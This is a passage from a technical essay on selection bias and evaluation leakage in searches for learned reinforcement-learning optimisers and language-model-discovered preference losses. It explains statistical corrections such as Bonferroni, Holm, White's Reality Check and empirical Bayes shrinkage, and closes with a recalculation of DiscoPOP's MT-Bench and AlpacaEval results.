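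In July 2024, Goldie and colleagues selected versions of OPEN on Space Invaders, once alone and once together with the three other games. They did not claim that the game was unseen. OPEN's training-time input came from the TA-LPO work, which had also selected on Space Invaders. A later team that reused OPEN's inputs could therefore depend on earlier results from Space Invaders even if it avoided the game in its own search.

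In 2025, Goldie and colleagues searched on Ant and counted the MinAtar games as out of distribution, even for optimisers that used OPEN's inputs. That is correct if "out of distribution" refers only to the new search, but the games may still have influenced the design of the optimisers being tested.

Later descriptions of a paper can be wrong, so the original is worth checking. Jackson and colleagues (2024) wrote that they followed the original training environments for LPG and LPO, and gave Space Invaders as LPO's, but the original LPO paper gives Ant. The 2023 GROOVE paper had correctly described LPO as transferring from continuous control tasks, such as controlling a robot's movements, to MinAtar.

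The same method works for any environment. The reader lists every environment in the new paper, including those in the appendix, and identifies the earlier papers that supplied the starting code, inputs and settings. They then look up each environment's role in those papers. Comparing hyperparameter tables and reading the full prompts also helps. If a paper does not state an environment's role, the entry should be "not stated", since the omission is not evidence that nobody tuned on that environment.

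### Why more seeds do not make up for few games

Researchers worried about this kind of reuse before language-model searches existed. In 2011, Shimon Whiteson and colleagues warned about evaluation overfitting in reinforcement learning, where a method becomes suited to the particular evaluation used to judge it. Whiteson, who therefore knew the problem well, is also an author of five of the eight papers in the table.

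In a small suite, a method can gain a lot by happening to suit one task. An objective that suits one unusual image among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images gains only 0.01 percentage points, whereas an optimiser that suits Asterix gains on a quarter of a four-game suite. When Goldie and colleagues (2024) trained OPEN on four games together, they divided each score by Adam's score on that game and averaged the results. They note that this favours games where Adam does poorly, and that OPEN prioritised Asterix and Breakout.

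Running more training seeds does not solve this. Suppose a new objective's true improvement varies between games with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measured improvement varies between seeds on the same game with a standard deviation of 8. If researchers test *K* games with *n* seeds each, the standard error of the average improvement is

√(10²/*K* + 8²/(*Kn*)).

More seeds shrink only the second term:

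| Games | Seeds per game | Measurements in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 5.5 points |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 5.1 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5.0 points |
| 57 | 1 | 57 | 1.7 points |

In this example, one measurement on each of 57 games is much more informative than 1,000 on each of four. The calculation assumes that the games are a random sample of those the researchers care about. If earlier searches have adapted the method to the four games, the average will also be too high.

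Published error bars can be misleading when a suite is small. For the main results of their 2024 and 2025 papers, Goldie and colleagues ran 16 seeds per environment and calculated 95% intervals by resampling the runs within each environment. These intervals show how precisely performance was measured on those environments, but not how much the result would change with different games. They also searched for each learned algorithm only once because of the cost, so the 16 seeds all test the same winner and cannot show how much winners would vary between searches.

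GROOVE's experiments provide direct evidence that the number of training environments matters. Jackson and colleagues (2023) trained LPG on different numbers of random grid-world levels and tested it on MinAtar. They found a statistically significant positive correlation between the number of levels and the scores. However, five hand-designed levels gave better results than 64 random ones. A few well-chosen environments can therefore be enough to develop a good algorithm, but it still needs to be tested on separate ones.

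### What the evidence shows about leakage, and why researchers share suites

Most of the leakage described here is possible but has not been measured. The matching learning rates suggest that information probably passed from one project to another, but they do not show how many points it added. Tuning in a test environment gives an algorithm information about that environment, but the 2025 comparison does not report how the same optimisers would have performed without it.

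There is stronger evidence of overfitting within a single project. The OPEN optimiser selected on four MinAtar games did well on those games, but on other environments it did worse than the language model's optimiser, which closely resembles Adam. Goldie and colleagues (2025) concluded that OPEN had overfitted. However, the language model's optimiser had the advantage of a tuned learning rate, which may explain some of the gap.

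Measuring leakage between papers would take a different experiment. Researchers could run one search with the inherited inputs and settings and another with inputs and settings developed on unrelated environments, then compare the two winners on the familiar suite and on new games. If the winner from the inherited setup did better only on the familiar suite, that would suggest leakage.

Some gains do carry over to new environments. Goldie and colleagues (2024) trained a version of OPEN on grid worlds and tested it on Craftax-Classic, a survival game that none of the earlier searches in the table report using. Over 32 seeds, OPEN clearly beat a version of Adam tuned on the same grid worlds and did only slightly worse than Adam tuned on Craftax-Classic itself. This is better evidence of transfer than another result on Breakout would be. A year later, the researchers tuned learning rates on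 Craftax-Classic, so it is no longer a fresh test for methods that inherit those rates.

The main argument for shared suites is that they reduce the computing needed. Lu and colleagues (2022) could train hundreds of agents per minute with Brax. GROOVE's search took three hours on one GPU, and OPEN took around one GPU-month. VeLO, a learned optimiser meant for a much wider range of machine learning problems, took 4,000 months of computing on Google's TPU chips. If every search needed new and demanding environments, few university groups could run a search.

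Shared suites also let researchers compare methods from different papers, provided the rest of the setup matches, which it often does not. Agents on Ant trained for 50 million steps in the OPEN experiments and 30 million in the 2025 comparison. Li and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable with published ones. Borrowing hyperparameters helps because researchers can use settings that already work well for the baseline, which makes an accidentally weak comparison less likely.

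Researchers can keep most of these benefits by searching on a shared suite and testing the winner on other environments. The final test needs far fewer training runs than the search. LPO's search tried about 21,500 variants of the drift function and trained at least one agent for each. Testing one winner and one baseline on ten new environments, with 16 seeds each, would take 320 runs, about 67 times fewer, though each run may be slower in the new environments.

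## Correcting the winner's score for the number of candidates

A researcher who knows how many candidates competed, and how much of their scores was luck, can estimate selection bias without training anything new. The methods in this section apply when the researcher fixes the list of candidates before scoring any of them. Random searches meet this condition, and so does a shortlist frozen before testing on new tasks. Most language-model searches do not, because earlier scores influence later proposals, so they need the stronger corrections described in a later section.

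### How large the bias is

Each candidate's score is its true quality plus noise. Suppose both follow bell curves, with standard deviation *t* for true quality across candidates and *s* for noise. The scores then have standard deviation √(*s*² + *t*²). Let *e*(*N*) be the expected maximum of *N* independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With *N* candidates, the winner is expected to score *e*(*N*) × √(*s*² + *t*²) above the average.

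Only part of this lead is real. On average, the real share is *t*²/(*s*² + *t*²), the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from quality. This gives three quantities:

- apparent gain = *e*(*N*) × √(*s*² + *t*²)
- true gain = *e*(*N*) × *t*² / √(*s*² + *t*²)
- selection bias = *e*(*N*) × *s*² / √(*s*² + *t*²)

For example, suppose a search scores 100 candidates on a scale from 0 to 1, with *t* = 0.03 and *s* = 0.04. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and *e*(100) is 2.508. The winner appears to be 0.125 better than the average candidate but is only 0.045 better, so the bias is 0.080.

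These gains are relative to the average candidate, which can easily be worse than the baseline. If it is 0.05 worse, the winner seems to beat the baseline by 0.075 but is actually 0.005 below it. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) derive the same bias formula for language models that rewrite their own instructions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, depending on the setting.

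Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 raises the bias only from 0.080 to 0.104. For small searches, looking up *e*(*N*) is better than using the common shortcut √(2 ln *N*), which gives 1.67 for four candidates instead of the correct 1.03. The shortcut is still too high for 100 candidates, where it gives 3.03.

Noise affects the bias more than the number of candidates does. Running each of the 100 candidates four times halves *s*, which reduces the bias to 0.028 and raises the true gain to 0.063, but takes 400 runs. With the original budget of 100 runs, the researcher could test 25 candidates four times each. The expected bias would then be 0.022 and the true gain 0.049, which is slightly more than the gain from running 100 candidates once each. A smaller search with more runs per candidate can therefore find a better objective and report a more accurate score.

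The formula assumes that the noise is equally large for every candidate, independent between candidates and unrelated to quality. It also assumes normal distributions, which fit badly when some candidates fail completely. If 20 of the 100 candidates train useless models that score 0.5 lower, *t*, the standard deviation of true quality, rises to about 0.20, and the formula gives a bias of only 0.02. But the winner will come from the other 80 candidates, for which the bias is still about 0.078. Researchers should therefore estimate *t* from the candidates that had a realistic chance of winning.

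Publishing only successful searches adds more bias. Hu and Tang consider a single candidate that is one standard deviation of noise worse than the existing method. It beats the existing method by luck about 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. Because there is only one candidate, correcting for the number of candidates would remove none of this bias.

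### Which noise to include

*s* should include the noise from everything that would change if someone repeated the experiment in the way the claim implies. For example, repeating an experiment behind the claim that a loss trains better chat models would mean training new models and asking them new questions, so *s* should include noise from both the training seeds and the choice of questions.

In the example above, *s* = 0.04 might combine a standard deviation of 0.024 from training seeds with one of 0.032 from test questions, since 0.024² + 0.032² = 0.04². A researcher who trained each candidate once can estimate the variation from test questions by resampling them, but cannot separate the variation from seeds from true quality. They would calculate a bias of 0.051 and miss the other 0.029.

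If all candidates answer the same questions, the difficulty of those questions affects all their scores and largely cancels out when they are compared. The remaining noise comes from questions on which the candidates perform differently. Hu and Tang's rewrites changed enough answers that the measured difference between a rewrite and the existing instruction had a standard error of roughly 4 to 11 percentage points with 16 questions, and 1 to 3 points with 256. About half of the variance was common to all rewrites, because they were all compared with the same instruction. This shared error raises or lowers every rewrite's measured gain together, so it does not affect which one wins and does not belong in *s*, but it still makes the gain over the existing instruction uncertain.

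Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured selection bias directly and found that it was often small. They trained 36,000 models in groups of 30, with randomly chosen settings, and from each group picked one model by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the two picks were the same model in nearly half of the groups. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model type and benchmark in their main results, picking by test accuracy raised test accuracy by less, on average, than one standard deviation across repeated runs.

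That result covers only luck in which test examples the researchers used. Both rules chose from the same trained models, so a lucky training seed could raise a model's validation and test accuracy together without showing up as bias. Someone who uses a discovered loss has to train a new model, without the benefit of that seed. One standard deviation between runs is also a lenient threshold, since many published improvements are smaller.

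For reinforcement learning on a fixed set of games, it is enough to account for variation between seeds if the claim concerns only those games. A claim about games in general must also account for variation between games, and four games are too few to estimate that well.

### With only the count and a p-value

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the candidate were no better than the baseline. Researchers conventionally accept an improvement when the p-value is below 0.05. *Backtesting*, an article about testing investment strategies, explains that this threshold fails after 100 attempts because some variables will pass by chance. If the tests are independent and no candidate is better than the baseline, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The probability of at least one false claim of improvement among all the comparisons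 is called the *family-wise error rate*.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies the winner's p-value by the candidate count, *N*. It keeps the family-wise error rate below 5% regardless of how the candidates are related, provided the count is complete and the original p-value is correct. The Šidák correction replaces *p* with 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. It is exact for independent tests, but the two corrections barely differ in practice.

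In the running example, suppose the baseline equals the average candidate and the researcher has measured it so often that the noise in its score is negligible. The winner's lead of 0.125 is 3.1 times the noise of one run, which gives a p-value of 0.0009. The Bonferroni correction raises this to 0.089 and the Šidák correction to 0.085. The winner therefore fails the test, but its expected true gain is still 0.045, so failing doesn't show that an objective is useless. With four runs per candidate, the winner's expected lead is 0.090 with a standard error of 0.02, and the corrected p-value is about 0.0003.

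With 100 candidates, Bonferroni requires an uncorrected p-value of 0.0005, which is hard to establish from a few runs. If a researcher estimates the noise from the winner's own three seeds, an ordinary t-test reaches that level only when the gain is about 32 times its standard error. Pooling the noise estimates from all 100 candidates reduces the required gain to 3.3 standard errors, but assumes that the candidates are equally noisy. That assumption can be badly wrong. For example, the pick-and-place program of Li and colleagues succeeded on only one of its three seeds.

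### Adding the spread of scores: a precedent from finance

Investment researchers faced the same problem earlier, since they can test millions of trading strategies on past prices and keep the best. They often compare strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return above a risk-free investment by the standard deviation of its returns. Bailey and López de Prado (2014) warn that ignoring the number of trials makes expectations too optimistic. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, their paper, estimates the highest Sharpe ratio that the same number of unskilled strategies would produce by luck, then calculates how far the winner exceeds it.

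The lucky maximum is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across trials multiplied by an approximation of *e*(*N*):

(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e)).

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the standard normal curve below which a chosen share of draws fall. For 100 trials the formula gives 2.53, close to the exact value of 2.508. The last step subtracts this maximum from the winner's score, divides the difference by its standard error, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The standard error is larger when returns are prone to extreme losses.

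A strategy with 60 months of normally distributed returns and a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.30 would score 0.99 if it were the only one tested. If it were the best of 100 strategies whose ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10, luck alone would be expected to produce a top ratio of 0.25, and the score would drop to 0.64. A score of 0.64 doesn't mean the strategy has a 64% chance of working. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd) lists that kind of misreading and the failure to adjust for multiple tests among five common errors.

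The same calculation works for discovered objectives, but it is strict. It treats all variation between trials as luck, even when some candidates really are better. In the running example, the lucky maximum is about 0.125, which equals the winner's whole apparent gain, although 0.045 of that gain is real. Even if all the candidates are equally good, a score of 0.95 requires the best of 100 to be about 4.2 standard errors above the baseline, compared with 3.3 under Bonferroni.

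### With every candidate's p-value

If a researcher wants to know which candidates beat the baseline, not just whether the winner does, Holm's method is better than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*N*, the second with 0.05/(*N* − 1), and so on, accepting candidates until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It controls the family-wise error rate under the same conditions as Bonferroni and never accepts fewer candidates.

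For five candidates with p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, Bonferroni sets a limit of 0.01 for all of them, so only the first passes. Holm starts at the same limit but raises it to 0.0125, 0.0167 and 0.025 for the next three candidates, so the first three pass. The winner's limit is the same under both methods, and with hundreds of candidates the next few limits are almost the same too.

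*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes a different test, which accepts the winner if its p-value is less than 0.05 times the next smallest. The rule does not use the number of candidates, but that number still matters because a large search is likely to produce a strong runner-up. If the winner's p-value is 0.0009 and the runner-up's is 0.03, the winner passes, although it would fail a Bonferroni correction for 100 candidates. If the runner-up's is 0.004, the winner fails. The simple form of the rule requires independent p-values. The rule can beat corrections such as Bonferroni only when some candidates are clearly worse than the baseline, as many are in language-model searches.

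### With every run's scores

The Bonferroni correction is too strict for similar candidates because it treats 100 variations on one loss like 100 unrelated losses. If the search log contains the individual scores behind each candidate's average, the researcher can correct more accurately by simulating how high the best score would be if no candidate were better than the baseline. The simulation should preserve the similarities between candidates.

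White's Reality Check, published in 2000 for economic forecasting, works as follows for candidates that answered the same test questions.

1. Subtract the baseline's score from each candidate's score on every question, and average the differences for each candidate. Record the highest average.
2. Draw a new set of questions at random from the old one, allowing repeats. Keep all the candidates' scores on each question together.
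3. Recalculate each candidate's average on the new set and subtract its original average, so that every candidate behaves as if it were exactly as good as the baseline.
4. Record the highest of these adjusted averages.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The corrected p-value is the share of repetitions in which the simulated maximum is at least as high as the real one.

If the 100 candidates are ten groups of near-copies, the simulated maximum behaves like the best of ten independent candidates. The winner then has to lead by about 2.6 standard errors, compared with 3.3 for 100 independent candidates. The simulation makes this adjustment without anyone having to decide which candidates count as copies.

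Step 3 treats terrible candidates as if they matched the baseline, so adding bad, noisy candidates to a search makes a good winner look less convincing. Hansen's 2005 test addresses this by dividing each average by its own standard error and by leaving candidates that are clearly worse than the baseline at their low level during the simulation. With 80 questions, "clearly worse" means about 1.7 standard errors below the baseline. Romano and Wolf's method, also from 2005, extends the idea to the whole list. It accepts every candidate above the simulated limit, removes them, recalculates the limit for the rest, and repeats until no more pass.

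The resampling has to match how the experiment was run. In reinforcement learning, seed 3 of one candidate usually has nothing in common with seed 3 of another, so the researcher should resample each candidate's runs separately. The baseline's runs are part of every comparison, so each round of resampling should draw them once and use that draw for all the candidates. These methods also need enough runs or questions. Three runs allow only ten different resampled sets, and resampling so few understates the noise. AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are plenty for estimating variation between instructions.

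### Similar candidates and the effective number of trials

Readers who have only the count and a p-value cannot resample, but they can replace the count with an *effective number of trials*, the number of independent candidates that would inflate the best score by chance to the same degree. Researchers in finance estimate this number by grouping strategies whose returns rise and fall together and counting the groups. Discovered objectives can likewise be grouped by whether their errors are correlated across questions or tasks. Similar code is weaker evidence that two candidates belong together, because a small edit to a loss can change training completely.

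The effective number of independent candidates depends on what it is used for. Suppose 100 equally good candidates have noise with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. The correlation lowers the expected maximum from 2.5 to 1.8 standard deviations, the same as for 16 independent candidates, so 16 is the right number for estimating bias. For a test at the 5% level, the winner has to beat the baseline by about 3.05 standard deviations, the same as for roughly 45 independent candidates. The two numbers differ because an error shared by all candidates cannot help one of them beat another, but it can make them all appear better than the baseline.

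A researcher who chooses the grouping after seeing the results can also keep merging groups until the effective number is low enough for the winner to pass. It is safer to report the full count first, then the effective number and the rule used to calculate it.

### An interval for the winner

A test doesn't show how good the winner is. The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable because selection favours candidates whose scores are too high. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the subject, uses this as its first example. If ten candidates are equally good and their scores have independent noise, the interval contains the winner's true quality only 78% of the time. With 100 candidates, this falls to 8%.

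*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2021) develops confidence intervals that account for selecting the candidate with the highest score. One of them, the conditional interval, uses the fact that the winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's. It contains the values of the winner's true quality for which the observed score would not be very surprising among scores above the runner-up's. The interval contains the true quality in 95% of the searches that the same candidate wins.

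The projection interval comes from a simpler method, which gives every candidate an interval wide enough that all the intervals contain their true values at once 95% of the time, and then reports the winner's. The table shows both methods for the running example, which has 100 candidates, independent noise of 0.04 and a winner that leads the baseline by 0.125.

| Interval | Runner-up leads baseline by 0.105 | Runner-up leads baseline by 0.045 |
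|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.047 to 0.203 | 0.047 to 0.203 |
| Conditional | −0.175 to 0.197 | 0.030 to 0.203 |
| Projection | −0.014 to 0.264 | −0.014 to 0.264 |

When the winner's score is far above the runner-up's, the conditional interval is almost the same as the usual one. When the two scores are close, it can become extremely long, because a score just above the runner-up's gives little information about how low the true value could be. The conditional interval's expected length is infinite. In large searches, the top two candidates often differ by less than the noise.

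Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid interval when the interval only has to be correct on average across searches. The hybrid starts with a very cautious projection interval and applies the conditional method inside it. If the first step has an error rate of 0.5%, the hybrid's lower limit in this example cannot fall below −0.037. In simulations with 50 options, the hybrid's median length was shorter than the projection interval's in every case they tried.

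Andrews and colleagues also applied their corrections to an experiment on matching donations to a charity. The corrected estimates for the most successful offer were below its usual 95% confidence interval, so an uncorrected analysis would have ruled out the values they consider most plausible.

These methods assume that the averages follow bell curves and that the size and correlation of the noise are known. With only three seeds per candidate, neither assumption holds well. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) makes the conditional calculation easier by adding planned randomness to the selection, which gives an exact formula for the correction. Researchers have to decide to add this randomness before choosing the winner, and it may sometimes lead them to pass over the highest-scoring candidate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on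 what the decision-maker wants to know. A method that estimates the winner's value well may poorly estimate how much better another choice would have been.

### A best estimate of the winner's quality

Someone deciding whether to use a discovered objective may care most about a single realistic estimate. Empirical Bayes shrinkage provides one by moving each score towards the average of all candidates. The researcher estimates the noise variance *s*² from repeated runs and subtracts it from the variance of the scores to find *t*². In the running example, *t*² is 0.0025 − 0.0016 = 0.0009. Shrinkage keeps a share *t*²/(*s*² + *t*²) = 0.36 of the winner's lead, which reduces it from 0.125 to 0.045, with a 95% range of about −0.002 to 0.092.

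The formula has no term for the number of candidates. If the assumed distribution of quality is right, a score of 0.125 implies the same true quality whether it came from a search of ten or 10,000. The count affects only how likely such a high score is. Researchers still need the losing scores because they show how much quality varies.

Hu and Tang shrank the winners' measured advantages in one of their runs, using estimates from that run's own data. With 16 questions, the winners' average advantage was 5.0 percentage points too high before shrinkage and within 0.6 points of the result on separate questions afterward. Single runs gave imprecise estimates of how much to shrink, so a correction that works on average can still be wrong for one winner.

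Shrinkage also fails when true quality does not follow the assumed bell curve. Andrews and colleagues found that it reduced but did not remove the bias in a simulation of selecting neighbourhoods with good prospects for children. Shrinkage can also correct too much when there is a real breakthrough. If 99 candidates are minor variations and one contains a new idea that works, shrinkage treats most of that candidate's lead as luck. A winner far ahead of the runner-up, as in the last column of the table above, is a reason to doubt the bell curve and test that candidate again.

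Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the bias in the winner's score without assuming how model quality is distributed. They repeatedly draw a smaller set of tasks from a benchmark, pick the best model on each set and measure how far its score there exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They average these differences and scale the result to the size of the full benchmark. They need smaller sets because standard resampling can fail when several models are nearly tied.

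On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the top two of 173 systems were tied at 79.2% in results from February 2026, and the method reduced this to 78.3%. The record had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. On AlpacaEval 2, the top score among 208 models fell from 77.83% to 77.29%. Corrections were largest on benchmarks with few tasks, reaching 3.86 points on one with 50.

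The method was tested by choosing winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Correction reduced the average error across 14 benchmarks from 2.38 to 0.73 points. But individual corrected scores are still uncertain. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, correction reduced the winner's typical error only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The method corrects for luck in the choice of tasks but not for luck in training. It can also overcorrect when real differences between candidates are about as large as the noise.

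### Selection in stages

Many searches test every candidate briefly and then run the best few again. The right correction depends on whether the final score includes the early runs. Suppose the researcher in the running example gives all 100 candidates one run and the top five another three. If the final score uses only the new runs, the remaining bias is about 0.018 and comes from choosing the best of five. Averaging all four runs raises the bias to about 0.026, because luck helped raise the first-run scores that got the finalists through. Both figures are far below the original 0.080, and the additional runs increase the total number of runs by only 15%.

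The count for a Bonferroni correction also depends on which runs the p-values use. It is five if they use only new runs and 100 if they include the old ones. The smaller count is valid only if the researcher chooses the five candidates before the new runs begin and the new runs replace whatever caused the early luck. For example, new training seeds on the same games do not remove luck that comes from the games.

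Discarding the early runs wastes some information. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) shows how to combine them with new runs of the winner by adjusting for the fact that the winner had the highest early score. The simpler version of the calculation, which treats the losers' scores as fixed, produces somewhat longer intervals, and the difference grows slightly with the number of candidates. For most searches, running the winner a few more times is easier to explain than this adjustment.

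### Freezing a shortlist after an adaptive search

Researchers can use fixed-list methods after an adaptive search if they freeze the finalists and score them on questions that the search never used. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed one such method, SIREN, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. It splits the new questions into two parts, uses one part to weight the finalists, and calculates the weighted score on the other. The published setup repeats this over ten splits. Resampling the questions then gives an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the weighting and the scoring.

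SIREN was tested on prompts for maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The experiment covered all 176 combinations of the two subjects, 11 language models, two methods of searching for prompts and four search budgets. Scoring the best finalist on the same questions used to pick it gave results 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

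Most of that difference comes from the choice of reference value, which is the score of SIREN's own weighted rule, rather than from selection bias. The rule weights the finalists almost equally. Of two prompts with 30% and 25% accuracy, the better one gets 51% of the weight. The reference is therefore close to the finalists' average quality, so the best finalist should score higher even without luck. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average errors were 0.22 points for picking the winner and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right about whether tuning had helped in 165 of the 176 cases.

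SIREN's default setting estimates the wrong quantity for someone publishing a single discovered loss. Lowering its "temperature" puts more weight on the best finalist but makes the intervals less reliable when finalists are nearly tied. In a simulation, 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time under a rule that always picked the top finalist, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% under the weighted rule. The guarantees also apply only to the frozen shortlist, not to how well the search would do if someone ran it again, and resampling questions does not show how the loss would perform with new training seeds.

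### Choosing a method

| Data available | Method | What it estimates or tests | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate count, noise and spread of true quality | Bias formula | Average excess in the winner's score | Qualities far from a bell curve; unequal noise |
| Candidate count and the winner's p-value | Bonferroni, or Šidák for independent tests | Whether the winner beats the baseline | Incomplete count; too strict for similar candidates |
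| Candidate count, spread of scores and the winner's standard error | Deflated Sharpe ratio, adapted | Whether the winner exceeds the expected lucky maximum | Too strict when candidates really differ |
| Every candidate's p-value | Holm | Which candidates beat the baseline | Little gain over Bonferroni in large searches |
| Every candidate's score on each run or question | White, Hansen or Romano–Wolf | Whether any candidate beats the baseline; Romano–Wolf also identifies which | Very few runs or questions |
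| Every candidate's score on each task | Resampling of Xu and colleagues | Winner's score after correction for luck in the choice of tasks | Misses training luck; may overcorrect |
| Every candidate's average, with the size and correlation of the noise | Hybrid interval of Andrews and colleagues | Plausible range for the winner's true quality | Poorly measured noise |
| Every candidate's average and repeated runs | Empirical Bayes shrinkage | Best single estimate of the winner's quality | Wrong assumed distribution, including a real breakthrough |
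| Frozen shortlist and unused questions | SIREN | Performance of a weighted choice among finalists | Default weights say little about the best finalist |

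## A chat-preference search recalculated: DiscoPOP

The paper that introduced DiscoPOP gives an approximate candidate count, scores for the seven best losses, standard errors for most of the later tests and a log of one search run. This is more than many papers on such searches report, and it is enough to recalculate the main results by hand.

### The loss that the search tried to improve

Developers often finish training a chat model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where someone has marked one answer as better. The older method trains a separate model to predict these preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to train the chat model to give answers that the separate model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the chat model directly on the pairs.

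DPO compares the model with a frozen copy from before this stage of training. For each pair it calculates

ρ = log(new probability of the preferred answer / old probability) − log(new probability of the rejected answer / old probability).

ρ starts at zero and grows as the model shifts towards the preferred answer. The loss is log(1 + e^(−βρ)), where Lu and colleagues fixed the constant β at 0.05. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, ρ is log 4, or about 1.39, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.659.

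Other functions of ρ can do the same job. SLiC, a human-designed alternative, uses max(0, 1 − βρ). Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for new functions. Only the loss changed between candidates. Every inner loop began with the same seven-billion-parameter chat model and made two passes through a small set of preference pairs, which took about half an hour on eight GPUs.

### What GPT-4 proposed and how MT-Bench scored it

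The first prompt contained four human-designed losses and their MT-Bench scores. The published log then lists 18 proposed losses. Four failed the validity checks, and the other 14 scored between 6.425 and 7.941. Only one, PADLL, beat DPO's 7.888. It is essentially DPO with half the weight on pairs where ρ is negative.

An MT-Bench score averages 160 grades, so one extra point on one answer raises the score by 0.00625, which is exactly the gap between DPO and SLiC in the prompt. GPT-4 treated differences this small as meaningful. When one proposal scored 7.872 and the best earlier one had scored 7.869, it described the result as a slight increase and developed PADLL from that proposal. It also made mistakes about larger differences. It wrote that a mixture of DPO and SLiC had slightly outperformed DPO, although the mixture's score of 7.738 was lower than DPO's.

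Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 objectives and listed seven. Sakana AI instead describes about 100 generations, which would mean roughly 78 scored candidates if the failure rate in the log was typical. The researchers also tried using Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 to propose losses. Any of those losses that they scored on MT-Bench and could have published would add to the count.

The table gives the MT-Bench scores with two of the AlpacaEval 2.0 results. The starting model is the chat model before preference training.

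| Loss | Main idea | MT-Bench | Win rate against GPT-4 (%) | Length-controlled win rate against the starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | baseline | 7.888 | 11.23 | 63.34 |
| DPO, official Hugging Face model | same loss | 7.810 | 11.99 | 59.88 |
| SLiC | baseline | 7.881 | 10.67 | 59.67 |
| KTO | baseline | 7.603 | 12.57 | 62.76 |
| DBAQL | mixes DPO with an exponential loss, depending on how much ρ varies | 7.978 | 10.68 | 54.40 |
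| AQL | mixes DPO with SLiC | 7.953 | 11.11 | 60.94 |
| PADLL | DPO with less weight on pairs where ρ is negative | 7.941 | 14.07 | 64.14 |
| AQFL | mixes DPO with SLiC, using a different rule | 7.931 | 13.63 | 64.41 |
| CELL | equal mix of DPO and an exponential loss | 7.925 | 10.27 | 57.48 |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | moves from DPO to an exponential loss as ρ rises | 7.916 | 13.21 | 65.18 |
| PFL | switches between weighted versions of DPO and SLiC | 7.900 | 8.15 | 56.14 |

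The best loss beat DPO by 0.090 on MT-Bench, but two models trained with DPO differ by 0.078. The scores of the seven discovered losses also span 0.078. If the two DPO models differ only by chance, the standard deviation of a single score is about 0.055. This estimate is very rough because it comes from one pair of models, one of which another team trained. With that much noise, the best of just 20 losses, all equal to DPO in quality, would be expected to score about 0.10 above DPO's true score by chance. The MT-Bench results are therefore weak evidence that the search found any improvement.

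### How the held-out tasks became part of the selection

Lu and colleagues tested all seven losses on three further tasks: AlpacaEval 2.0, summarising Reddit posts and writing positive film reviews. They found that PADLL and LRML did consistently well. They then gave LRML the name DiscoPOP because of its performance and unconventional properties. Sakana AI similarly says that LRML got the name because it performed well across numerous benchmarks.

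The search did not use these tasks, but results on them helped determine which loss was published. They are therefore not unseen tasks for DiscoPOP, and its scores on them partly reflect that selection. If the researchers had committed beforehand to the MT-Bench winner, they would have published DBAQL, which did worse than their own DPO model on all four AlpacaEval measures. LRML ranked sixth of the seven on MT-Bench.

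LRML's unusual shape was another reason for choosing it. Its formula is

(1 − *w*) × log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + *w* × e^(−βρ),

where *w* = 1/(1 + e^(−ρ)) at the β used in the search. When ρ is very negative, *w* is close to zero and the loss is almost the same as DPO. When ρ is large, the exponential term takes over. Between about −2.4 and 1.4, however, the loss rises as ρ rises. Every pair starts at ρ = 0, so the first training steps push the model towards the rejected answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that this region might help by trapping pairs with unreliable labels. In the film-review data, 1.35% of pairs ended up there, and the two answers in those pairs were much closer in quality than usual.

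### Recalculating the AlpacaEval results

The researchers compared each model with GPT-4 and with the starting model, with and without a correction for length. In the next table, *z* is the difference between two scores divided by the standard error of that difference, assuming independent errors. The corrected *p* is Bonferroni-adjusted for seven losses.

| AlpacaEval comparison | DiscoPOP | DPO | *z* | One-sided *p* | Corrected *p* | Strongest baseline | *z* against that baseline |
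|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, raw | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 1.4 | 0.08 | 0.56 | KTO, 12.57 ± 1.00 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4, length-controlled | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 2.1 | 0.02 | 0.13 | official DPO model, 14.73 ± 0.71 | 0.05 |
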